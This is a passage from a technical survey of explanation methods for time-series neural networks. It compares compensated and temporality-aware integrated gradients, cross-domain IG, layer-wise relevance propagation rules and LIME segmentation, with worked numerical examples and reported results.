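Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, keep the zero baseline and correct the scores afterwards. For one recording, they compute each electrode's contribution with Shapley sampling, which estimates the Shapley value from random samples, and again with ordinary IG. They then add the difference between the two results to the IG scores of every other recording. One recording should suffice in theory, but they used ten to reduce sampling error.

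Whether a single correction fits all recordings depends on the network. Suppose the network processes each channel separately and adds up the results, so that $f(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the whole series of channel $i$. The IG score of channel $i$ is then $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$. Changing the baseline shifts this score by the same amount for every recording, so a constant correction is exact. Kawai and colleagues' more general argument, that the integral of the gradients has the same value along any path, holds only for the total. Sarpong and Commey point out that the shares of individual inputs depend on the path, so the correction is only approximate in a network that mixes channels.

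The results fit this analysis. Kawai and colleagues trained two kinds of network to distinguish the EEGs of people with alcoholism from those of controls, and compared the attributions with full Shapley sampling. The table gives Spearman's correlation for the alcoholism class.

| Network | Accuracy | Ordinary IG | Compensated IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels processed separately | 69.5% | 0.260 | 0.994 |
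| Channels mixed | 77.1% | 0.323 | 0.793 |

In the network with separate channels, ordinary IG produced similar scalp maps for both classes, while compensated IG produced nearly opposite ones, as expected when evidence for one class counts against the other. Kawai and colleagues estimate that compensation needs about 95% less computation than full Shapley sampling for 200 recordings. However, the network best suited to compensation was also the less accurate one.

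The comparison favours compensated IG because the correction comes from the method used as the standard. Shapley sampling has an implicit baseline, although Kawai and colleagues describe it as free of one. As Sarpong and Commey explain, its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an expected output. When a network processes channels separately, compensated IG should therefore give roughly the same result as averaging IG over many recordings. It replaces the zero baseline with an average one.

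### Paths that keep the pattern intact

Even with a sensible baseline, the inputs along the path can cause trouble. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING* (temporality-aware integrated gradients), describe problems with the usual baseline of zero. Every input on the path is then a scaled-down copy $\alpha x$ of the original series. If pressure drops ten steps after a temperature spike in the original, it also does so in the half-height copy. IG therefore never measures how the model's output changes when such a pattern is broken. The extreme case is a model that rescales every window to the same height before using it, because the rescaled window is the same almost everywhere along the path.

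The second problem is that the scaled series may be unlike anything in the training data (off-distribution). The model's gradients on such series may be meaningless, but they count as much as any others in the average. How serious this is depends on the data. A series halfway between an engine window and the channel averages may look like an ordinary flight, but a heartbeat scaled to a tenth of its normal height is unlike any real one.

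TIMING keeps parts of the series at their real values while scaling down the rest. In the version that Jang and colleagues ran in their experiments, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a position $\alpha$ and multiply the whole window by it.
2. Pick 50 random segments, each 10 to 48 time steps long and within one channel, and restore their original values. Segments may overlap.
3. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability for this mixed window, and discard the gradients of the restored points.
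4. Move to the next $\alpha$ and repeat with new segments.
5. For each point, average the gradients from the steps in which it was scaled down, and multiply the average by the point's value.

The default settings are 50, 10 and 48 for hospital records with 48 hourly time steps and 32 variables. With these settings, more than half of a window keeps its real values on average. In principle, the method should run a complete IG calculation for each choice of segments. Jang and colleagues prove that drawing new segments at each step estimates the same average, so the method needs about as much computation as ordinary IG.

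Jang and colleagues also tried restoring single points at random, which breaks up the pattern but leaves isolated readings that stand out from their scaled-down neighbours. Restoring segments preserves stretches of real signal, but it still creates jumps at the segment edges and can leave one channel at full height while a related one is near zero. TIMING therefore probably reduces the off-distribution problem rather than solving it. It scored higher than ordinary IG on all six real data sets that Jang and colleagues tested, by a measure they introduced in the same paper.

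TIMING keeps sensitivity and implementation invariance but loses completeness, as the product $f = x_1 x_2$ shows when both inputs are at 1. When both inputs are scaled down together, each gets 0.5, as in ordinary IG. When only $x_1$ is scaled down and $x_2$ stays at 1, $x_1$ gets 1. If these two cases are equally likely, the average score of $x_1$ is 0.75, and the same holds for $x_2$. The scores add up to 1.5, although the output changes by only 1, because each input's average includes cases in which it gets full credit for an effect that needs both.

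The scores can still rank the inputs, but they no longer divide up the prediction, and their sum cannot be used to check whether there are enough steps. A user can instead repeat the calculation with more steps and new random segments to see whether the ranking holds. Points with a value of zero still get a score of zero.

### Ranking frequencies instead of time steps

Sometimes no ranking of time steps gives a useful explanation. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small network by hand to distinguish waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One of its filters passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and the other passes those above. Ordinary IG highlights time points at regular intervals, which reveals little about how the network works. IG computed on frequencies attributes the output to the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component, which matches the network's design.

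Their method, cross-domain IG, uses a transform $T$ that turns the series $x$ into components $z = T(x)$, such as frequencies. The transform must be differentiable and have an inverse $T^{-1}$ that is differentiable too. The method then applies IG to the combined function that first turns the components back into a series and then runs the model:

$$a_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(T^{-1}(z' + \alpha(z - z'))\big)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha$$

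The model stays unchanged. Frequency components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues extend the formula by treating the real and imaginary parts as two inputs and adding their scores. Completeness still holds, so the frequency scores add up to the same output difference as the time-step scores. The path problem also remains, because halving every frequency component halves the series, and the path from a zero baseline therefore passes through the same intermediate series as before.

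Kechris and colleagues applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a window where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the highest scores fell on the heart's frequency and its double. In a window where it was off by about 27 beats per minute, the highest scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably from movement. For a model that detects epileptic seizures, the researchers separated the EEG into statistically independent sources. The source with most of the epileptic activity ranked first, and those with muscle interference scored close to zero.

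On the heart-rate network, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. Deleting a frequency alters every time step in the window, so the larger change doesn't prove that the frequency ranking is better.

A ranking of frequencies cannot be compared directly with a gradient's ranking of time steps, because it shows which frequencies mattered but not when. Transforms that split the series by both time and frequency show roughly when each frequency mattered. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transform can give clean-looking but misleading maps. They used only straight paths and a baseline of zero, but a transform also makes other baselines easier to construct. For example, to measure how much a model relies on the daily cycle in electricity consumption, the baseline could be the same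 series with only that cycle removed.

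## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. Each neuron's share is called its relevance. LRP then divides that relevance among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP does not need a path or a chosen baseline.

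Suppose neuron $j$ receives the values $x_i$ through weights $w_{ij}$. Each input contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The contributions and a constant $b_j$, the bias, add up to $z_j$, and an activation function $g$ turns this sum into the neuron's output $x_j = g(z_j)$. The procedure that Bach and colleagues introduced then has five steps:

1. Run the network on the window and store all these values.
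2. Set the relevance of the chosen output to its own value, $f(x)$, and the relevance of any other outputs to zero.
3. Split each neuron's relevance $R_j$ among its inputs according to a rule, usually in proportion to the contributions $z_{ij}$.
4. For each neuron in the layer below, add up the shares it receives. The total is its relevance $R_i$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the input, where the relevances are the attributions $a_{t,d}$.

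### Rules for splitting relevance

The basic rule, LRP-0, uses the contributions as they are:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become huge. With contributions of 5 and −4.99, one input gets 500 times the neuron's relevance and the other −499 times. LRP-epsilon limits this by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

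$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

LRP-alpha-beta instead splits the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, including the bias.

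Papers differ on the sign of $\beta$ in this last rule. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$. In their notation, $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ gives positive relevance to inputs that lower the neuron's value. Koenen and Wright also use $\alpha + \beta = 1$, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses $\alpha - \beta = 1$. A reported value of $\beta$ is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

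The network $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ from the section on gradients shows how the rules differ. If both inputs are 1, the ReLU neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, and the network's output is 4. LRP assigns all of this output to the ReLU neuron as relevance, then splits it between the two inputs. The table also includes LRP-gamma, which multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before the split.

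| Rule at the ReLU neuron | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| LRP-epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |

LRP-gamma approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ as $\gamma$ grows (*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, 2025).

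With three inputs, the choice of rule can change the ranking. If the contributions are 5, −4 and 1, LRP-0 ranks the second input second by absolute value, but the rule with $\beta = 0$ gives it a score of zero and ranks it last. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the $\beta = 0$ rule as informative for classifiers, where users look for evidence in favour of a class, but warns that opposing effects often have a physical meaning in regression. For the engine, this rule would hide the readings that shorten the predicted life.

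### Conservation and where it leaks

Bach and colleagues built LRP around conservation, which means that each neuron's inputs together receive exactly that neuron's relevance. The scores of all input points therefore add up to $f(x)$. Integrated gradients (IG) has a similar property, completeness, but its scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's output for a baseline.

Conservation alone does not make scores meaningful. Splitting the 4 units of relevance above by the absolute size of the contributions would give $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The scores still sum to 4, but $x_2$ gets a positive score although it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that many different splits satisfy conservation.

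The usual rules also satisfy it only approximately. For a neuron with positive $z_j$, the inputs together receive

$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The rest goes to the bias and the epsilon term. In the table, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ absorbs 0.8 of the 4 units, and a very large $\varepsilon$ would absorb nearly everything. The alpha-beta rule needs no epsilon, but if a neuron has no negative contributions, $\alpha = 2$ gives its inputs twice the neuron's relevance because the $\beta$ term has nothing to subtract.

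Biases matter more in regression than these small numbers suggest. Suppose the engine network uses standardised inputs and predicts 90 remaining cycles for a window in which every reading equals its average. All inputs are then zero, so the entire prediction comes from the biases. LRP-0 gives every point a score of zero, so the scores sum to zero instead of 90.

There are several ways to treat the bias:

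- Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, treat it as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1. This neuron keeps its share of the relevance, which never reaches the inputs.
- Bach and colleagues also allow the bias's share to go back to the inputs. *XNAP* (2020), which explains an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, has a factor $\delta$ for this purpose. Setting it to 1 conserves the total.
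- Some programs leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the inputs divide all the relevance among themselves in proportion to their contributions.
- Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, propose a different attribution method that reports separate scores for biases and inputs.

Redistributing the bias's share to the inputs makes their relevances sum to the output, but it also attributes to the readings a constant that the network would add to any window. Keeping the bias separate seems more informative for a ranking, if the user also reports how much relevance the bias absorbed.

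### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input if the biases take their share. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016. It is enough to show that every neuron's relevance equals its value times its gradient:

$$R_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

This is true at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the gradient of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. If it is true in one layer, LRP-0 gives the layer below

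$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{x_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The fraction $x_j/z_j$ is 1 when the ReLU is active, because the ReLU then outputs $z_j$ unchanged, and 0 when it is off. These are the values of the ReLU's derivative, so by the chain rule the last sum equals $\partial f/\partial x_i$. The statement therefore holds for the layer below and, by the same argument, for every layer down to the input.

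Sarpong and Commey state the equality for networks without biases, but the proof also holds with biases as long as $z_j$ includes them. However, the scores generally no longer add up to $f(x)$ once the network has biases.

Because of this equality, the rule can be computed as gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends this because it involves no division and therefore needs no epsilon. The equality also means that LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. A reading of zero always scores zero, and a neuron that is switched off passes no relevance back.

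Dejl and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with a heart-attack model, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$. Chest pain ($x_1$) raises the risk, while pain that worsens with breathing ($x_2$) lowers it. If both are present, the output is zero and both symptoms score zero, although the output would be 0.9 with chest pain alone. They found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their fully connected networks had conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

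### What breaks the equality

A nonzero epsilon changes the fraction in the proof to $x_j/(z_j + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an active neuron with $z_j = 10$ passes on 99% of what it would under LRP-0, but one with $z_j = 0.1$ passes on only half. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes LRP-0 as noisy in deep networks, so suppressing weakly active neurons in this way can be a reason to choose a larger epsilon than numerical stability requires.

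The alpha-beta rule departs further from gradient times input. In a ReLU network that Koenen and Wright trained on simulated data with four input variables, LRP-0 matched gradient times input exactly. The alpha-beta rule set all the negative scores to zero when it passed on only positive relevance, and a milder version stretched the positive scores and compressed the negative ones. Leaving biases out of the denominator also breaks the match with gradient times input and can reverse the signs of scores.

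Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-epsilon works like backpropagation with each activation function's slope $g'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. The two are equal for a ReLU but can differ for other activation functions. For tanh at $z = 3$, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33, so LRP passes on over 30 times as much as the gradient does.

LRP-0 can help with saturation. In the earlier model with output $\tanh(10\,x(1)) + 0.01\,x(50)$, when both readings are 1, LRP-0 gives the first reading a score of 1 and the last a score of 0.01. The gradient ranked the last reading above the first.

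The ratio $f(z)/z$ becomes very large near $z = 0$ if the function is not zero there. At $z = 0.01$, a sigmoid has a value of about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with such functions on images of handwritten digits. They suspect that the large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features. Gates in recurrent networks use sigmoids, which is one reason LRP needs separate rules for gates.

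### Gates in an LSTM

At each time step, an LSTM multiplies its old memory by the forget gate and adds a new signal multiplied by the input gate. LRP-0 can split the sum in proportion to its two terms, but it has no rule for dividing relevance between the factors of each product. For a product $p = g \cdot s$ of a gate and a signal, gradient times input gives each factor a score of $p$, so the scores add up to twice the product.

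Arras and colleagues compare several ways to divide the relevance of such a product:

- **Signal-take-all** gives everything to the signal and nothing to the gate.
- **The proportional rule** divides it in proportion to the values that enter the gate's and the signal's activation functions. These values can have opposite signs. If they are 2 for the gate and −1 for the signal, the gate gets twice the relevance and the signal gets −1 times the relevance.
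- **The half rule** gives each factor one half.

Arras and colleagues prefer signal-take-all because gates control the flow of information but are not meant to be information. They tested the rules on 50 small LSTMs that had learned to add two marked numbers in a series. The correct scores for this task are known, because each marked number should get a score proportional to its value and all other time steps should get zero.

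| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| LRP, half rule | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| LRP, proportional rule | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

In a second test, LSTMs subtracted the second number from the first. Only signal-take-all and gradient times input gave correlations near 1 for the first number and near −1 for the second. For a larger LSTM that classified film reviews, deleting the words that the proportional and half rules ranked highest had almost the same effect as deleting random words.

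These results favour signal-take-all, but the LSTMs in the arithmetic tests had a single memory cell. Arras and colleagues report that the rule did worse with more cells, probably because the gates then stored some of the numbers.

They also built a case in which signal-take-all misses a decisive event. In their game, coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM without forget and output gates learned to predict the final reward, with the moneybag opening the input gate of its coin counter. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance, while the proportional and half rules detected it. The same could happen with a sensor channel that indicates the engine's flight phase. If the channel acts only through the gates, signal-take-all puts it at the bottom of the ranking however much the prediction depends on it.

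Relevance can also fade as LRP propagates it back to earlier time steps. Arras and colleagues show that, in a simplified LSTM, the relevance of an early step contains the product of all later forget gates, as its gradient does.

Unnormalised relevance can also explode at time steps that carry no information about the class. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) tested a recurrent network on 100-step series that differed only at step 80 and found the problem at the early steps. To prevent this, the paper normalises relevance so that its total stays constant over time. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) applies this kind of normalisation to each layer inside an LSTM cell.

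### Attention and normalisation

In a transformer, attention gives each time step a weighted average of values computed from other steps. The network also computes the weights from the data, so LRP again has to divide relevance between two multiplied factors, here the weight and the value. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to these layers in *AttnLRP*. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, while an earlier method, CP-LRP, sends none through the attention weights. The choice resembles the one between the half rule and signal-take-all. CP-LRP can credit readings for their contribution to the values, but not for their effect on the attention weights.

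Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged. If the values reach the output only through this layer, their gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to zero, whatever the output is. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. LRP can avoid this cancellation by treating the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass.

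Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than existing methods on language models and vision transformers, which is only indirect evidence for time series. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models. It multiplies each input by a modified gradient, then ranks the inputs by their average absolute score over many windows. The paper uses this average as a stand-in for the average squared gradient, but the two may rank inputs differently because only the average score depends directly on the size of the input values.

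*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier rules for transformers ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each element's place in the sequence, so the total leaves out the relevance that belongs to position. This could matter for a forecasting model that relies on when a reading occurred as well as on its value.

Convolutional networks often use batch normalisation. After training, it applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel, so LRP can treat it as a linear layer with a bias. Programs often merge it with a neighbouring convolution, which leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the relevance scores.

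Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, and batch normalisation then subtracts 1, which gives an output of 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, LRP-$\alpha\beta$ assigns the inputs scores of 4 and −2 if the two layers are separate, but 2 and −0.5 if they are merged. LRP-$\alpha\beta$ therefore violates implementation invariance, which IG satisfies. LRP-0 gives 3 and −1 in both cases.

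### Relevance of frequencies

In *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, Mey and Neufeld (2022) trained convolutional networks on the frequency spectra of machine vibrations. Because the inputs are frequencies, ordinary LRP ranks them directly.

For a model that takes the raw series, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, add a layer in front that turns frequencies back into time steps. The model itself stays the same. The added layer is linear, since each reading $x_t$ is the sum of the values $x_{t,k}$ that the waves of different frequencies $k$ have at that moment. LRP can therefore continue one layer further:

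$$R_k = \sum_t \frac{x_{t,k}}{x_t}\, R_t$$

If a reading of 2 is the sum of 3 from a slow wave and −1 from a fast one, and its relevance is 4, a proportional split gives the slow wave 6 and the fast wave −2, which still total 4. This split requires dividing by the reading $x_t$, which can be near zero. With LRP-0 in a ReLU network, however, $R_t$ is $x_t$ times its gradient, so $x_t$ cancels out.

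Cross-domain IG, described in the previous section, also ranks frequencies without changing the model. It needs many gradient calculations along a path, while LRP needs one backward pass. But LRP scores depend on the rules used to propagate relevance through the model, and any error in the time-step scores carries over to the frequency scores.

### Reporting an LRP ranking

LRP is a family of methods, and a single analysis may use several of them. For image networks, for example, a common approach is to apply different rules in different layers. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), a paper on predicting how long equipment will last, lists three rules, including LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon.

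New types of layer require further choices of rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to limit these choices by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of for whole layers. This makes LRP easier to apply to a new network, but someone still has to choose how to split relevance between the factors of a product.

The reasons for choosing a rule also belong in the report. Mey and Neufeld preferred the basic rule to LRP-epsilon because its maps looked clearer. Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but a clear map may not accurately show which inputs the model relied on.

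*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* shows how much the choice of LRP rule can matter, even in a small network. It compared LRP with gradient times input on a ReLU network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system. The signed scores from LRP-epsilon had a correlation of 0.95 with those from gradient times input, but the correlation was only 0.68 for a variant with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. For absolute scores, which most rankings use, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. In the paper's maps, this variant uses the alpha-beta rule in only one layer and epsilon in all the others.

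"LRP ranked fuel flow first" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule each layer used, the value of epsilon, and how the implementation handled biases, products and normalisation.

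## LIME on a segmented time series

LIME only needs the model's outputs for altered inputs, so it also works for models without useful gradients. The output of a random forest changes in jumps and is flat in between. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that its gradients, and therefore its integrated gradients (IG), are zero everywhere. On a time series, LIME has six steps:

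1. Cut the window into $S$ segments.
2. Draw $n$ random masks. Mask $i$ has an entry $z_{i,s}$ for each segment $s$, which is 1 to keep the segment and 0 to mask it.
3. Turn each mask into a sample $x^{(i)}$ by filling the masked segments with a replacement value.
4. Run the model on every sample.
5. Give each sample a weight $\pi_i$, which is larger the closer the sample is to the original window.
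6. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, and read its coefficients as the scores of the segments.

The fit in the last step minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(f(x^{(i)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{s=1}^{S}\beta_s z_{i,s}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{S}\beta_s^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the distance between sample $i$ and the original, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The last term of the sum, the ridge penalty, keeps the coefficients small. Ribeiro and colleagues instead limited the number of nonzero coefficients to $K$. They chose the $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those features by ordinary least squares.

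If a segment of the engine window has a coefficient of −12, its real readings lower the predicted life by about 12 cycles compared with the replacement values.

### Why LIME needs segments

If LIME masked each of the engine window's 3,200 points separately, the linear model would have 3,201 unknowns. A few hundred samples give only a few hundred equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit them perfectly. The ridge penalty then picks the set with the smallest coefficients, whether or not it describes the network.

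Ten segments of 16 time steps leave 11 unknowns and only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible masks. A program can run the model on every mask, which removes the sampling error if the replacement value is fixed. But if each segment spans all 20 channels, LIME can only rank stretches of time. To rank channels as well, it has to segment each channel separately. Ten segments per channel make 200 segments and $2^{200}$ possible masks, so LIME has to sample masks at random again.

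In Garreau and Mardaoui's proof, the number of samples required for a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of segments, so doubling the segments multiplies the required samples by 128. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in practice the increase is probably much smaller.

### One score for every step in a segment

The linear model's inputs indicate only whether each segment is present, so LIME can't distinguish the time steps within a segment and gives them all the same score. Gradients, by contrast, rarely have exactly the same value at two time steps.

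Suppose LIME is applied to the fading recurrent model $h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t)$, with segments of five steps and a replacement value of zero. The first of 50 readings is again 1,000 and the others are 1. The first segment scores 5.76 and the last 4.10. Nearly all of the 5.76 comes from the first reading, and steps 2 to 5 together add only 0.03. Yet those four steps tie with the first step for first place because they share its segment's score, while the final reading, which adds 1, ranks below them. If a user asks for the top three steps, the answer depends on how the program breaks ties.

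When segments differ in length, the ranking of time steps also depends on how each segment's score is assigned to its steps. Suppose a segment of 40 steps scores 0.4 and one of 5 steps scores 0.2. Copying each score to every step in its segment ranks the long segment's steps first. Dividing each score by the segment's length gives 0.01 and 0.04 per step, which reverses the order. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, recommend dividing, because the step scores then add up to the segment's score. They tested this with SHAP, which also masks segments but estimates their Shapley values. Dividing improved their evaluation results in most cases, especially for very uneven segments, and changed almost nothing for equal ones.

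### What the coefficients converge to

For a linear model, a short calculation gives LIME's scores. Let $w_u$ be the model's weight for point $u$, $x_u$ the point's value and $r_u$ its replacement. Keeping segment $s$ instead of masking it always changes the output by the same amount, whatever happens to the other segments:

$$\beta_s = \sum_{u \in s} w_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

The output is therefore an exact linear function of the mask. Without a penalty, the regression recovers these values from any sufficiently varied set of samples, and the weights $\pi_i$ make no difference because the fit has no error to weight. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for image patches, but their proof does not require the patches to be connected or to come from an image, so it also covers segments. A segment's LIME score equals the sum of the IG scores in that segment if IG uses the replacement as its baseline.

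For other models, the coefficients depend on the kernel width. With a very wide kernel, all samples count equally, and each coefficient converges to the average output with the segment kept minus the average output with it masked. Suppose a model returns 1 if a certain heartbeat pattern is intact and 0 otherwise. If the pattern lies within one segment, that segment has a coefficient of 1. If it extends over $p$ segments, masking any of them destroys it, and each has a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$.

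So the segment borders can decide the ranking. Suppose the model also adds 0.4 to its output for a second pattern, which lies within one segment. The first pattern ranks first with a score of 1 if it also lies within one segment, but if the borders cut it into three pieces, each piece scores 0.25 and the second pattern ranks first.

Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with summed IG scores on trained image networks. The Jaccard overlap between the two methods' top five patches was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for one with 159 layers, still well above the 0.05 expected by chance. The exact coefficients differed considerably, so the methods agreed more on which patches rank high than on how much each contributes.

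### How a kernel width can hide a feature

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes LIME for tabular data, which uses bins instead of masks. This version divides each feature's values into four bins with equal shares of the data and draws new values at random. The linear model's only inputs are whether each new value falls into the same bin as the original.

If the model being explained is linear with weight $a_j$ for feature $j$, the coefficients converge to values proportional to these weights, which are also the model's gradient. A feature that the model ignores gets a score near zero. The formula is equivalent to

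$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{x}_j^{\,\text{out}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the weighted means of the new values inside and outside the original's bin. If these means happen to coincide, the coefficient is zero, however large $a_j$ is.

The kernel width can change the sign of a LIME coefficient. Suppose a standardised reading is 0.5 and its bin runs from 0 to 0.67. A wide kernel gives weight to values from the whole distribution, so the mean outside the bin is slightly negative and the coefficient has the same sign as $a_j$. A narrow kernel concentrates the weight around 0.5, so most of the weight outside the bin lies above 0.67 and the coefficient has the opposite sign. The coefficient is zero at a width of about 0.70.

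Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function depends equally on both inputs. At a width of 0.53, only the second coefficient vanished. More samples would not help, because the coefficient converges to zero.

LIME with on-off masks does not have this problem for linear models, because the formula in the previous section does not contain the kernel width. The problem does arise when a user passes a time series to the table version, with one column per time step. Garreau and von Luxburg extended the theory to the default table version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). They again found scores proportional to the weights of linear functions, but also found misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, such as random forests.

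### Where to cut

The simplest option is to divide the series into segments of equal length, called uniform segmentation. This can cut a heartbeat in half, so several papers place the borders according to the data. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) extended LIME to forecasting models and compared six kinds of segmentation. Some use the matrix profile, which records how much each short stretch of the series differs from the most similar stretch elsewhere.

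| Segmentation | How it places the borders |
|---|---|
| Uniform | At equal distances |
| Exponential | At growing distances, with the longest segment at the end |
| Matrix profile, slopes | Where the matrix profile changes most sharply |
| Matrix profile, bins (two versions) | Between stretches with different levels of the matrix profile |
| SAX | Where the series moves from one band of values to another |

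Exponential segmentation seems a poor fit for many forecasters, because the latest readings often matter most and here they all share one score.

Schlegel and colleagues replaced the top-ranked points with zeros and compared the resulting change in forecasting error with the change after replacing random points. A ratio above 1 means the ranking did better than chance. Uniform segments worked well on windows of 24 steps, while slope-based segments did better on windows of 72 steps of traffic data. There, slope-based segments reached a ratio of 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18 for a fully connected network. They suggest that the last result may reflect that network's much poorer forecasts, and they describe their results as preliminary.

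Later evidence favours segments of equal length. Papadeas and colleagues compared eight kinds of segmentation on five data sets and four classifiers. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method for placing the borders did, and equal-length segments did as well as or better than most alternatives. One reason is that the other methods often produced segments of nearly equal length. The main exception was a set of star brightness recordings with 4,767 steps, where three methods produced very uneven segments and the best choice depended on the evaluation test. These results come from SHAP, but LIME also requires a choice of segments.

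The number of segments can also change LIME's results considerably. Mey and Neufeld, whose segments are bands of vibration frequencies, found that this number and the number of features LIME keeps both had a large effect, so they ran LIME with many combinations of the two and averaged the resulting maps. Averaging also breaks up many of the ties within segments, because the segment borders differ from run to run, but it doesn't show which combination was right.

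If the relevant property is present throughout the window, moving the segment borders doesn't help. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as retro, where no set of image patches can explain the label. A hum of constant frequency in a vibration recording poses the same problem for time segments.

### The replacement value

In the formula for linear models, the replacement $r_u$ appears where IG has its baseline, so a segment whose readings equal the replacement scores zero. Solís-Martín and colleagues tried five replacements on the engine data: zero, one, the segment's mean, uniform random noise, and normal random noise.

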